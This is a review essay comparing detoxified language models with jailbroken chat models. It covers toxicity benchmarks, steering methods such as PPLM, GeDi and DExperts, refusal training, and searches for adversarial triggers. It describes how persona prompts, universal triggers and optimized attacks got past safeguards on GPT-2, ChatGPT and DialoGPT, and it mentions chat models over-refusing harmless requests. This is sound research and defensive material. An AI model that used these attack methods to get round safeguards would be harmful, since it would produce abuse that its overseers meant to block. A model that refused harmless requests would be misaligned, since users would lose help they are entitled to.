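# From Detoxified Language Models to Jailbroken Chat Models: What Carries Over and What Does Not

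## Two safety problems and the claim that they are one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Two safety problems have appeared in these programs since 2019. The first was that early models wrote insults, slurs and threats, sometimes even after a harmless opening. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers found ways to make this rarer, but they also found that a hostile opening brought much of the abuse back. The second problem arose with chat models, which answer questions and carry out instructions. From 2022, developers trained these models to decline harmful requests, but users soon found prompts that made them comply anyway.

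In both detoxified language models and chat models, training suppressed a behaviour and a well-chosen prompt brought it back. A few papers treat these as the same phenomenon. Whether the papers are right depends on what each kind of model does with its input and on what the training changed.

### Continuing a text

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. It generates text by sampling a token from its predicted probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. It continues a question or an instruction as it would any other text.

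On the web, the opening "He slammed the door and shouted that his neighbour was a complete" is usually followed by an insult, so a good base model puts much of its probability on words like "idiot". The rude output is an accurate prediction, not a malfunction.

The web contains many such sentences. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how many using Perspective API, a commercial classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 by the estimated probability that readers would find it rude or disrespectful. Of the roughly 8 million web documents used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, 4.3% (about 340,000) scored 0.5 or more, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums when it collected the data. The share was 2.1% in an open replica of the corpus. These figures are rough because the classifier is imprecise and tends to overrate text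 that merely mentions a minority identity, but they are close to earlier estimates for the internet at large.

A few per cent of abusive text in the training data is enough for a model to produce abuse, because the model learns which openings come before abuse as well as how rare it is. Gehman and colleagues cut 100,000 web sentences in half and gave the first halves to five base models as prompts. Even when the prompt was harmless, at least one of 25 sampled continuations scored 0.5 or more for toxicity about half the time. Many of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

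Detoxification is any change to a model's data, weights or sampling that makes such continuations less toxic. Gehman and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-2. Two changed the model itself, either by training it further on documents with low toxicity scores or by training it on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic and then putting the non-toxic label in front of every prompt. The other three left the model alone and changed how it chose words. One raised the odds of tokens associated with clean text, and another set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swear words to zero. The third, a 2019 method called PPLM, used a small toxicity classifier to shift the model's internal state away from abusive text at each step. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2. All five methods reduced toxicity without eliminating it.

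All these methods act on the words the model is about to generate. None includes a step that determines what a person wants and whether to comply, because in plain text continuation nobody has asked for anything.

### Answering a request

Companies wanted models that people could instruct, but predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They trained InstructGPT from OpenAI's GPT-3 in three further steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts with such examples. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement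 learning to adjust the fine-tuned GPT-3 until its outputs scored highly on the reward model. The steps from ranking onward are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

InstructGPT followed instructions, including harmful ones. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues called following harmful instructions perhaps their models' greatest limitation, and left refusals for later work.

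A month later a team at Anthropic supplied them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set crowdworkers two tasks. In one, they asked a model for ordinary help and marked the better of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke it, either by seeking help with a harmful goal (the paper's example is planning a bank robbery) or by drawing out toxic language, and marked the worse response. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes each resulting data point as a prompt, a pair of responses, and a crowdworker's label. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their name for the reward model) trained on data from only one task did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to a would-be bank robber is the one a crowdworker would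 mark as worse in the second task. Preference models trained on both kinds of data handled both tasks, rewarding help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where the request was harmful. Refusal training, which here means supervised and preference training that teaches a chat model to decline, originated with this work.

Preference training usually penalizes the KL divergence between the model being trained and the model it started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, here over the next token, differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the first gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the second. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of this divergence. Doubling the gain therefore requires about four times the divergence, so each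 further gain of the same size adds a larger penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end by a shorter road. In RLHF, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, sets out, the human preferences first train a reward model, which then trains the language model; DPO drops the reward model and trains on the preferences themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, reports results as good as those of existing RLHF algorithms or better, with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the best model that RLHF could produce in theory, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes, in slightly different symbols, as

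p_new(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, p_ref the model before preference training, and r the reward. β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to p_ref, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the old probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward. With a large β, the factors stay near one and the model changes little. A badly rated response gets a tiny factor, but an exponential is never zero, so any response the old model could write keeps some probability. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows why someone might expect preference training to make a behaviour rare without eliminating it.

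Another example about the neighbour shows how the two problems differ. Suppose a user types "How do I get past the lock on my neighbour's front door?" A base model might continue with another question, as if the line came from a list of questions on a forum. A chat model treats the line as a request, which it can answer or refuse. If it answers, every word may be courteous, and a toxicity classifier would not flag it, because the harm lies in what somebody could do with the information. Swapping "idiot" for "mystery" fixes the slammed-door sentence, but no such swap would fix the lock-picking answer. The same answer would be fine for someone whose neighbour has asked for help, so the right response depends on who is asking and why.

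Some cases belong to both problems. A user can ask a chat model to write an insult, and the harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues mixed harmful goals with toxic language.

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a refusal-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise decline. In the more formal definition Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give in *Jailbroken*, an attacker alters a request that the model is trained to refuse, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. They did not grade the answers for accuracy. By this definition, nobody can jailbreak a base model, because it has no refusal to get around.

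Attackers also control less of a chat model's input. With a base model, whoever writes the prompt controls all the text before the continuation. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a chat application inserts its own markers between the user's message and the model's answer, so the attacker never writes the last tokens the model reads before answering. They think this makes attacks considerably harder.

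### From 2019 to 2023

- 2019: Wallace and colleagues find nonsensical strings that trigger toxic continuations in GPT-2.
- 2020: Gehman and colleagues publish their benchmark of 100,000 prompts and their comparison of detoxification methods.
- 2021: Xu and colleagues report a side effect of detoxification: it can weaken a model's grasp of text from under-represented groups.
- March and April 2022: OpenAI describes InstructGPT, which follows harmful instructions, and Anthropic describes an assistant that learns to refuse them.
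- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. Users share jailbreaks on blogs and social media soon afterwards, as *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) recounts.
- June and July 2023: Carlini and colleagues, and then Wei and colleagues, publish systematic studies of attacks on chat models.

### Who has drawn the link

Few papers explicitly state that the two problems are one, and the clearest statement makes the link through its citations. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) write that alignment can be "surprisingly easily undone" and cite four papers, the 2019 one on GPT-2 triggers and three from 2023 on aligned models. The 2019 paper does not fit the claim, because GPT-2 was then a base model with no alignment to undo, and the triggers brought out something that training had never tried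 to suppress. Lee and colleagues' own experiment is a better argument because it combines the old problem and the new training method in a single model. They applied DPO to GPT-2 to reduce toxicity and found that it had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it.

Other papers connect parts of the two problems without claiming that they are one. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues called their prompts "similar in spirit" to the 2019 triggers, except that theirs occur naturally in web text. Ouyang and colleagues placed InstructGPT next to earlier work on steering base models, including PPLM, and thought that combining such methods with RLHF was promising. Carlini and colleagues set out to "unify" research on alignment with research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a neural network fail. They tested chat models by searching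 for inputs that produce toxic words, and chose toxicity mainly because a program can check for it easily. Toxic words therefore stood in for harm in general, a substitution they made for convenience and did not argue for. Anyone who uses the detoxification results to predict jailbreaks has to make the same substitution.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, distinguish jailbreaks from classic adversarial examples. An adversarial example causes an error, as when a few altered pixels lead an image classifier to mistake one object for another, whereas a jailbreak elicits an unsafe ability that the model already has. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* makes the same distinction. *Bleeding Pathways* (2025) instead calls jailbreaks the adversarial examples of aligned language models. It argues that the space of possible inputs is far too large for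 any training to cover, and that an attack works by blurring the model's internal distinction between safe and harmful prompts.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different steps. A successful jailbreak first causes a chat model to treat a harmful request as harmless, which is an error much like a classifier's. The model then produces the harmful answer competently, which is not an error. Wei and colleagues' distinction between making an error and exercising an ability does not separate jailbreaks from detoxification. GPT-2 also exercises an ability, learned from the web, when it finishes a hostile sentence with an insult, so their test groups the toxic continuations of 2019 with jailbreaks rather than with misclassified photographs. The difference is that GPT-2 had no request to misjudge, so the first step was absent.

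### Four claims

"The same failure" can therefore mean several things, and a person could accept some of them while rejecting others. The supposed continuity comes apart into four claims:

1. Training lowers the probability of the unwanted behaviour but leaves the ability in the model.
2. Context in the prompt can restore the behaviour.
3. Good average scores hide this.
4. Refusal training adds a decision about the request that detoxification lacked, so the analogy is limited.

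Claim 1 goes back at least to Gehman and colleagues, who asked whether a language model can ever fully "forget" its toxic training data. It does not entail claim 2, because an ability might survive in the weights where no prompt can reach it. Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by changing weights, which supports claim 1 but leaves claim 2 open. A restored behaviour is also weaker evidence of a surviving ability when the prompt contains that behaviour, because a model given a prompt full of insults may only be copying them.

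*Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (January 2023) is an early illustration of claim 3. It ran ChatGPT on Gehman and colleagues' prompts and found a toxic fraction of 0.005, against 0.007 and 0.009 for two other models. All three figures are so close to zero that the benchmark barely distinguished the models. Yet when the researchers assigned ChatGPT a persona in the prompt, they judged its safeguards against toxic language inadequate. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) still treats it as accepted that alignment has greatly improved average behaviour without ensuring robustness to adversarial prompts.

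Claim 4 is in tension with the other three and is also the most dated, though it describes refusal training well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that such training treats the safety of a prompt as a binary decision to comply or refuse. They illustrate the result with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3, a refusal-trained model, fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one whose wording hinted at bad intent.

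For GPT-5, OpenAI changed what its safety training rewards. The reward for a response is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for compliance with the safety policy, so a seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however useful it is, and a safe but useless one earns little. OpenAI tested two versions of a model, identical except for their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The new method made answers safer than refusal training did on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and did about as well on openly malicious ones. The evidence comes from OpenAI, which also trained the reasoning model that graded the answers.

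In one respect this brings chat models closer to detoxification than refusal training did, because training again grades the text the model produces. But supervised examples still teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial one and a refusal, and it should still refuse a user who states an intent to do harm. *ALTSTEER* (August 2026) calls refusal-centred safety shallow and brittle and describes a growing move towards training on outputs. Its own method, however, keeps the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and changes only what the model writes in response to the requests it would otherwise refuse.

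## Benchmark measurements of detoxified models, 2019 to 2021

The detoxification papers of 2019 to 2021 contain the earliest measurements relevant to claims 1 to 3, which concern how often and in what context a model produces a given kind of output. The models tested were GPT-2 and others of its generation, none of which had refusal training. Most of the papers used RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020, so its design affects nearly every number below.

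### The prompts and the two scores

Gehman and colleagues took their sentences from OpenWebText, the open replica of GPT-2's training corpus. They scored the sentences with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of its 0-to-1 scale, because abusive sentences are too rare online for a random sample to contain many. Then they cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. About 22,000 of the first halves scored 0.5 or more and count as toxic prompts, and the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. Half of the whole sentences scored 0.5 or more, so over a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of sentences that turned abusive later.

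For each prompt, a model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. It usually does this by nucleus sampling, which at each step draws only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Perspective API scores every continuation for toxicity. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Gehman and colleagues also ran each model with no prompt.

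A continuation that a model writes once in a thousand tries will usually be missing from a sample of 25, and one that needs a token from the discarded tenth of the probability mass cannot appear. A score near zero therefore means that a behaviour has become rare, but the model may still be able to produce it.

### Five ways to detoxify GPT-2

Non-toxic pretraining continues a model's original training on cleaner text. Gehman and colleagues ranked documents by toxicity score, kept the cleanest 2% (about 150,000 documents, none scoring above 0.032) and trained GPT-2 on them for three more passes. The model still learns to predict the next token, so insults become less likely only because the new documents contain very few of them. The same procedure with the most toxic documents raised toxicity probability without a prompt from 0.33 to 0.93.

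Attribute tokens are the toxic and non-toxic labels placed in front of training documents. The model learns which kind of text follows each label, so it still learns from toxic documents, but prompts never include the toxic label.

The other three methods do not change the model's weights. At each step, a language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and converts these scores into probabilities. Vocabulary shifting adds a bonus to the logits of non-toxic tokens. To set the bonus, Gehman and colleagues froze GPT-2 and learned how strongly each token in its vocabulary is associated with toxic and non-toxic text, then multiplied those associations by three. A token's bonus is the same in every sentence, so "pig" gets the same adjustment in a farming report as in an insult. The word filter sets the logit to minus infinity for any token that would complete a banned word.

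PPLM changes the model's internal state as it generates text, leaving the words of the prompt unchanged. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) trained a one-layer toxicity classifier on GPT-2's internal representations. Before each new token, the model computes its probabilities as usual, and the classifier estimates how toxic the passage is becoming. The program then calculates which small change to the model's stored representation of the preceding text would lower this estimate fastest. It applies such a change three to ten times, and the model recomputes its probabilities from the altered state.

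Without constraints, this procedure soon produces gibberish that satisfies the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty that keeps the altered probabilities near the original ones, and blended the two sets before sampling. PPLM is slow because it requires repeated passes through the model.

### Steering with a second model, or with the same one

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, looked for a cheaper way to let a classifier guide the choice of words. They trained a small language model on comments with a toxic or non-toxic label in front. During generation, GeDi runs the small model twice on the text so far, once under each label. A token that is likelier under the toxic label is evidence that the text is toxic, and Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a probability, for every candidate token at once, that the text including that token is non-toxic.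 GeDi then reweights the large model:

P_new(token) ∝ P(token) × P(non-toxic | text so far, token)^ω

The formula uses ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the results must be rescaled to add up to one. A larger ω steers the output more strongly. GeDi also drops some of the tokens with the lowest non-toxic probability. With the largest GPT-2, it took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.1 for PPLM and 0.06 for GPT-2 alone. Human raters scored 100 samples per model from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and the average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how Krause and colleagues trained the small model.

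Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the Bayesian step and compared two models directly. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), and combined their predictions with those of the base model:

P_new(token) ∝ P(token) × (P_expert(token) ÷ P_anti-expert(token))^α

Suppose the base model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.20 after the sentence about the neighbour, the expert gives it 0.05 and the anti-expert 0.25. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, the factor is (0.05/0.25)², or 0.04, and the probability falls to 0.008 before rescaling. As in the formula for preference training in the previous section, the old probability is multiplied by a factor that can be tiny but not zero. An anti-expert tuned on only about 650 toxic comments, paired with an expert tuned on equally little data, reduced toxicity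 to roughly GeDi's level.

The algorithm in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) runs a single model on the prompt twice, once as it stands and once after a sentence saying that the text contains, for example, a threat. It then lowers the probability of words that the added sentence makes more likely. If Δ is a word's probability without the added sentence minus its probability with it, the algorithm multiplies the word's original probability by e^(λΔ) when Δ is negative and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A word that goes from 0.01 to 0.03 has a Δ of −0.02, so with λ = 100 the factor is e^(−2), about 0.14.

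This method bears on claim 1 because it depends on the ability it suppresses. A model with no concept of a threat would not change its predictions after the announcement. Schick and colleagues tested for such concepts separately by asking models whether a text contained one of six undesirable attributes, such as profanity. The largest GPT-2 agreed with Perspective API on 73% of texts on average, while the smallest did no better than chance. Methods that act only during generation leave the weights unchanged, so the model's underlying ability necessarily survives.

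### Prompts against training

Gehman and colleagues' toxicity probabilities for GPT-2, before and after each of their five methods, were:

| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Non-toxic pretraining | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Attribute tokens | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Word filter | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
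| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Non-toxic pretraining reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability by 73% with no prompt, 52% on non-toxic prompts and 33% on toxic prompts. PPLM reduced it by 85%, 65% and 44%. Both methods removed a smaller share of the toxicity when the context was more likely to elicit it. Vocabulary shifting did not follow this pattern and had little effect in any condition (6%, 19% and 9%).

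Some of the slope is an artefact of the measure. Non-toxic pretraining lowered toxicity probability by slightly more percentage points on toxic prompts (29) than without a prompt (24). Toxicity probability also has a ceiling, because a prompt counts only once however many of its 25 continuations are toxic. If every continuation in a given column had the same independent chance of being toxic, the table would imply that non-toxic pretraining cut that chance by 76%, 60% and 57%. These figures are rough because real prompts differ a great deal, but by this estimate most of the difference between the reductions on toxic and non-toxic prompts disappears.

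A simpler comparison does not depend on the scale. GPT-2 after non-toxic pretraining had a toxicity probability of 0.59 with a toxic prompt, compared with 0.48 for untreated GPT-2 with a non-toxic prompt. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than changing the model, which is good evidence for claim 2. It is weaker evidence that a hidden ability came back, since a toxic prompt supplies the style that the model continues. The rise from 0.09 to 0.23 on non-toxic prompts is less open to that objection because those prompts contain little abuse to copy.

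The results in PPLM's row look better than they would have if it had been tested like the other methods. Because PPLM takes so much compute, Gehman and colleagues ran it on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000 and drew 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic. Its score of 0.49 with 10 draws would rise to at most 0.81 with 25, if all toxic prompts carried the same risk. They also ran it on a larger GPT-2 and sampled from only the ten most likely tokens. Without PPLM, the larger model was about as toxic as the small one, so the size probably matters less than the sampling. In Liu and colleagues' test, with 25 continuations for each of 1,000 non-toxic prompts, PPLM barely changed the score (0.518 against 0.520).

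Gehman and colleagues counted 327 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more from every model, including the detoxified ones. For the five untreated base models alone, the count was 1,225. At least one detoxified model therefore stayed below 0.9 on roughly three quarters of those 1,225 prompts. The 327 prompts are a third of one per cent of the benchmark, too few to change an average score much.

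Schick and colleagues used the 1,225 prompts as a hard test. They generated only one continuation per prompt, using the largest GPT-2, so their percentages are not comparable with the table. Perspective API rated 61% of the continuations toxic without treatment, 52% after non-toxic pretraining, 45% with a word filter and 30% with the strongest self-debiasing. In one of their examples, the prompt is a news sentence that breaks off in the middle of a quoted death threat. GPT-2 finished the threat in exactly the same words with and without mild self-debiasing. This makes sense because when the context already makes a threat almost certain, telling the model that the text contains a threat adds nothing, so Δ stays near zero and the penalty never applies.

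Liu and colleagues used an easier test. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, they measured a toxicity probability of 0.520 for a large GPT-2, 0.360 after non-toxic pretraining, 0.217 with GeDi and 0.128 with DExperts. Because they ran no toxic prompts, these figures do not show whether DExperts has the same slope. Their second experiment, which steered GPT-2 towards positive sentiment, comes closer to testing this. On neutral prompts, 94% of the continuations were positive. On prompts that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25, only 36% were. Further pretraining on positive text gave 77% and 14% respectively. Steering seems to work less well against a contrary context, even when the attribute is as harmless as positive sentiment.

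The evidence on claim 3 is similar. Toxic prompts still drew abuse from PPLM about half the time, though its score on unprompted text (0.05) would suggest that the problem was nearly solved. The benchmark exposes that gap because it separates kinds of prompt. However, its prompts are ordinary web text cut in half, and nobody wrote them to defeat a detoxified model, so the 327 are a minimum for what context can do. Dathathri and colleagues did test PPLM against the nonsensical triggers that Wallace and colleagues' 2019 search produces, and the share of toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. If those triggers came from a search against plain GPT-2, as the use of the released code suggests, the result does not show what a search against the steered model would have found.

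The prompts contain no requests either. A half-sentence about an argument in a bar gives a model nothing to grant or decline, so the benchmark provides no evidence about claim 4. It also became much less useful once chat models such as ChatGPT scored close to zero on it.

### Three defences at once

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) provides the best evidence that a hostile prompt does not always make a detoxified model abusive again. The team trained a base model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large web corpus in which only 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training data. They then tested three defences, alone and together.

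The first method was to remove every training document above a chosen toxicity score and train a new model on the rest; the strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents. The second was an output filter. The model writes a continuation and a separate classifier scores it. If the score is too high, the model tries again, up to four attempts in total. If all of them score too high, the program returns the least toxic one. The third was PPLM.

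| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Data filter and output filter | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The two filters and PPLM together cut toxicity probability on toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.08, a fall of 91%. The two filters reached the same rounded score without PPLM. PPLM alone was the weakest of the three, lowering the probability only to 0.76, a far smaller reduction than in Gehman and colleagues' table.

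These results limit claim 2 more than claim 1. Claim 2 holds for a single intervention but largely fails, on natural prompts, for a stack. Claim 1 is harder to judge because data filtering is meant to stop the ability from forming, not to suppress it afterward, and it partly succeeded. Loss, the average penalty for predicting real text badly, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones, so the filtered model was much worse at predicting abuse. Yet it still produced abuse on 41% of toxic prompts. It may have learned from abusive sentences in documents with low overall scores or picked up the tone from the prompt, and the benchmark cannot separate the two. The output filter leaves the model's ability intact and catches abusive text after the model produces it. Both kinds of filter are also among the remedies for jailbreaks discussed later.

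### What the low scores cost

Perspective API scored both the training data for the filter and the final results, so part of the measured improvement could come from fitting Perspective API's scoring. To reduce this risk, Welbl and colleagues used a different classifier for the output filter. They also had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The average human toxicity rating fell along with the automatic score, so the methods did reduce toxicity as people perceive it.

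After strong detoxification, human raters found most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 not toxic. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30% contained the word "gay". Schick and colleagues found a similar gap between automatic and human ratings in a smaller test of 100 hard prompts, where Perspective API rated 69% of GPT-2's continuations toxic and human raters rated 39% toxic. Self-debiasing roughly halved both figures. So the 0.08 probably overstates the remaining abuse, which strengthens Welbl and colleagues' result as counter-evidence. Pushing the number lower might remove harmless text about gay people and very little abuse.

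Filtering made the model worse at language in general. The strictest data filter raised its loss to about that of an unfiltered model a third of its size, although raters noticed little difference in grammar or coherence. The decline was uneven across groups. The model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well before filtering, but predicted those about women less well afterwards. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss in the standard model and the largest increase after filtering. Performance also fell more on tweets in African-American English, which the standard model already predicted less well, than on tweets in White-aligned English, the variety closer to what American schools teach.

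Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had already found the same pattern in GPT-2 with other methods. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which rises as a model assigns a text lower probability. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mention a minority identity. Untreated GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African-American English that it had on White-aligned English, and the ratio approached 400 at the strongest GeDi steering they tested. Some of the increase in perplexity reflects a mismatch between the comments used to train the detoxifiers and the tweets used to test them, but that mismatch would affect both dialects.

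Crowdworkers compared continuations of 100 tweet openings. They found all the methods' text less toxic than GPT-2's, but the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the opening was in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often on these openings as on those in White-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels. Many annotators do not know African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also often target minorities, so the names of minority groups appear disproportionately in text labelled toxic. Each method in the study learns from such labels, directly or through a classifier, and so steers the model away from the dialect and the names as well as the insults. Chat models later showed a related fault, over-refusal, in which they declined harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

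The usual measurements can miss this harm, because a filter could reject every sentence that mentions an actress and hardly change the loss. Welbl and colleagues proved that an output filter cannot raise the loss per token by more than −ln(ε) ÷ n, where ε is the smallest share of samples the filter accepts and n is the document's length in tokens. For a filter that accepts as little as 1% and a document of 100 tokens, the limit is about 0.05, compared with a loss of 2.4 for their standard model.

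## Searches for the worst prompt, from GPT-2 to chat models

RealToxicityPrompts estimates how often a model produces abusive text when prompted with ordinary web text. A search instead looks for the worst case, the input that makes a chosen output most likely. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^28 possible strings of six tokens, and a benchmark of 100,000 prompts covers almost none of them. A program can search these strings by repeatedly altering one and keeping the changes that make the chosen output more likely.

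If a search finds a string that works, the weakness exists, however good the model's average score. If it finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was poor, and the result alone doesn't show which.

### Racist text from GPT-2

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that produce a chosen effect whatever text they accompany. Most of their experiments made classifiers and question-answering models give wrong answers, but one aimed to make GPT-2 write racist text. The string goes in front of whatever the user types, and the program looks for the string that minimizes

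average over y and t of Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | string, t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Here y is one of a set of racist texts, yᵢ is its i-th token, t is the user's text, and p is the probability GPT-2 assigns to that token after everything before it. If p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the logarithm falls from about −0.01 to −0.69, so minimizing the sum makes the racist texts more likely. The researchers targeted a set of texts because no string could make GPT-2 produce the same sentence after every possible input. They first used racist tweets as targets and non-racist tweets as the user's text. Later they used thirty racist statements of their own, averaging about ten tokens, and these worked about as well, even when the search left out the user's text.

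Wallace and colleagues ran the search on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, and it returned six tokens that make no sense together. They read 100 samples that the model wrote after this string and judged 98% to be racial or offensive and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement. One of the six tokens names a minority group, but that token alone led to explicit racism in only 2% of 100 samples. The full string still produced egregious text when they replaced that name with another group's.

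The string contains no insult for the model to copy, so the racist sentences must draw on what GPT-2 learned in training. This makes the experiment better evidence of a stored ability than a benchmark prompt full of abuse. But this GPT-2 had not been detoxified, so the experiment shows only what a base model contains and not how detoxification fails. A fair test of claims 1 and 2 would run the search against a detoxified model. Dathathri and colleagues tried such strings on PPLM but apparently did not run the search against it.

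### Dialogue models before ChatGPT

Few researchers ran that test. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) still called the existing work on attacks against text generation "relatively thin". The clearest exception is an early study of models much smaller than GPT-2.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, trained dialogue models on technical-support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles. They wrote 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid", and searched for messages that would make each one likely. A search succeeded if it found a message that made the reply's words at least about as probable as those of a typical real reply. After each success, they adjusted the model to make that reply less likely after that message, then searched again.

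They also searched for inputs that would trigger 500 similar replies kept out of training. The hit rate fell from 12.6% to 2% for the support chats, from 27.6% to 13.4% for the telephone conversations, and from 36.6% to 12.2% for the subtitles. Adding 2,000 paraphrases to the training list lowered the rates to 0%, 2.6% and 6%. Training against searched inputs therefore also lowered the hit rate for replies that were not on the list.

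Training hardly changed the models' replies to ordinary messages, with more than 90% overlap between the ten most likely replies before and after. Even before training, the malicious replies were rarely the model's most likely output. A test on ordinary conversation would therefore have shown neither the weakness nor the repair, which supports claim 3. The training did have a side effect similar to the damage detoxification did to ordinary language. It made common words from the malicious list unlikely everywhere, until He and Glass exempted a few such as "you" and "are".

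Mehrabi and colleagues attacked DialoGPT, a GPT-2-style model with further training on Reddit conversations. They started with the 2019 method, which produces gibberish strings that are easy to spot. Measured with GPT-2, those strings had a perplexity of about 10 million, compared with 39 for DialoGPT's normal conversation. A modified attack produced messages that fit the conversation, with a perplexity of about 160. Human raters found around 20% of DialoGPT's replies toxic after either kind of attack.

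Mehrabi and colleagues' defence does not change the model. A classifier checks each reply, and if the reply is toxic, the program works out which words in the other speaker's message caused it, hides them from the model and generates a new reply. The defence stopped every attack, as judged by that same classifier. When the researchers applied it to GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts, toxic continuations fell by 81% according to the same classifier, but by 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. They also reused their existing attacks without optimizing them against the defended system, so the perfect score applies only to attacks that were not designed to beat the defence.

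*Why So Toxic?* (2022) tested chatbots with questions that a fine-tuned GPT-2 had written to look harmless. Depending on the version of the questions, between 6.7% and 10.6% drew a toxic reply from BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Further training on conversations that recover politely from an offensive remark reduced this to between 2.8% and 5.7%, and a safety filter reduced it to about 1%. The same gap limits these results, because nobody tuned the questions to get past the defences.

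*Why So Toxic?* also tried one of Mehrabi and colleagues' optimized attacks and got toxic replies from DialoGPT only 2% of the time, compared with their 20%. Part of the gap arises because the 2% includes only cases in which the question was not toxic, while Mehrabi and colleagues had found that more toxic attacks were more effective.

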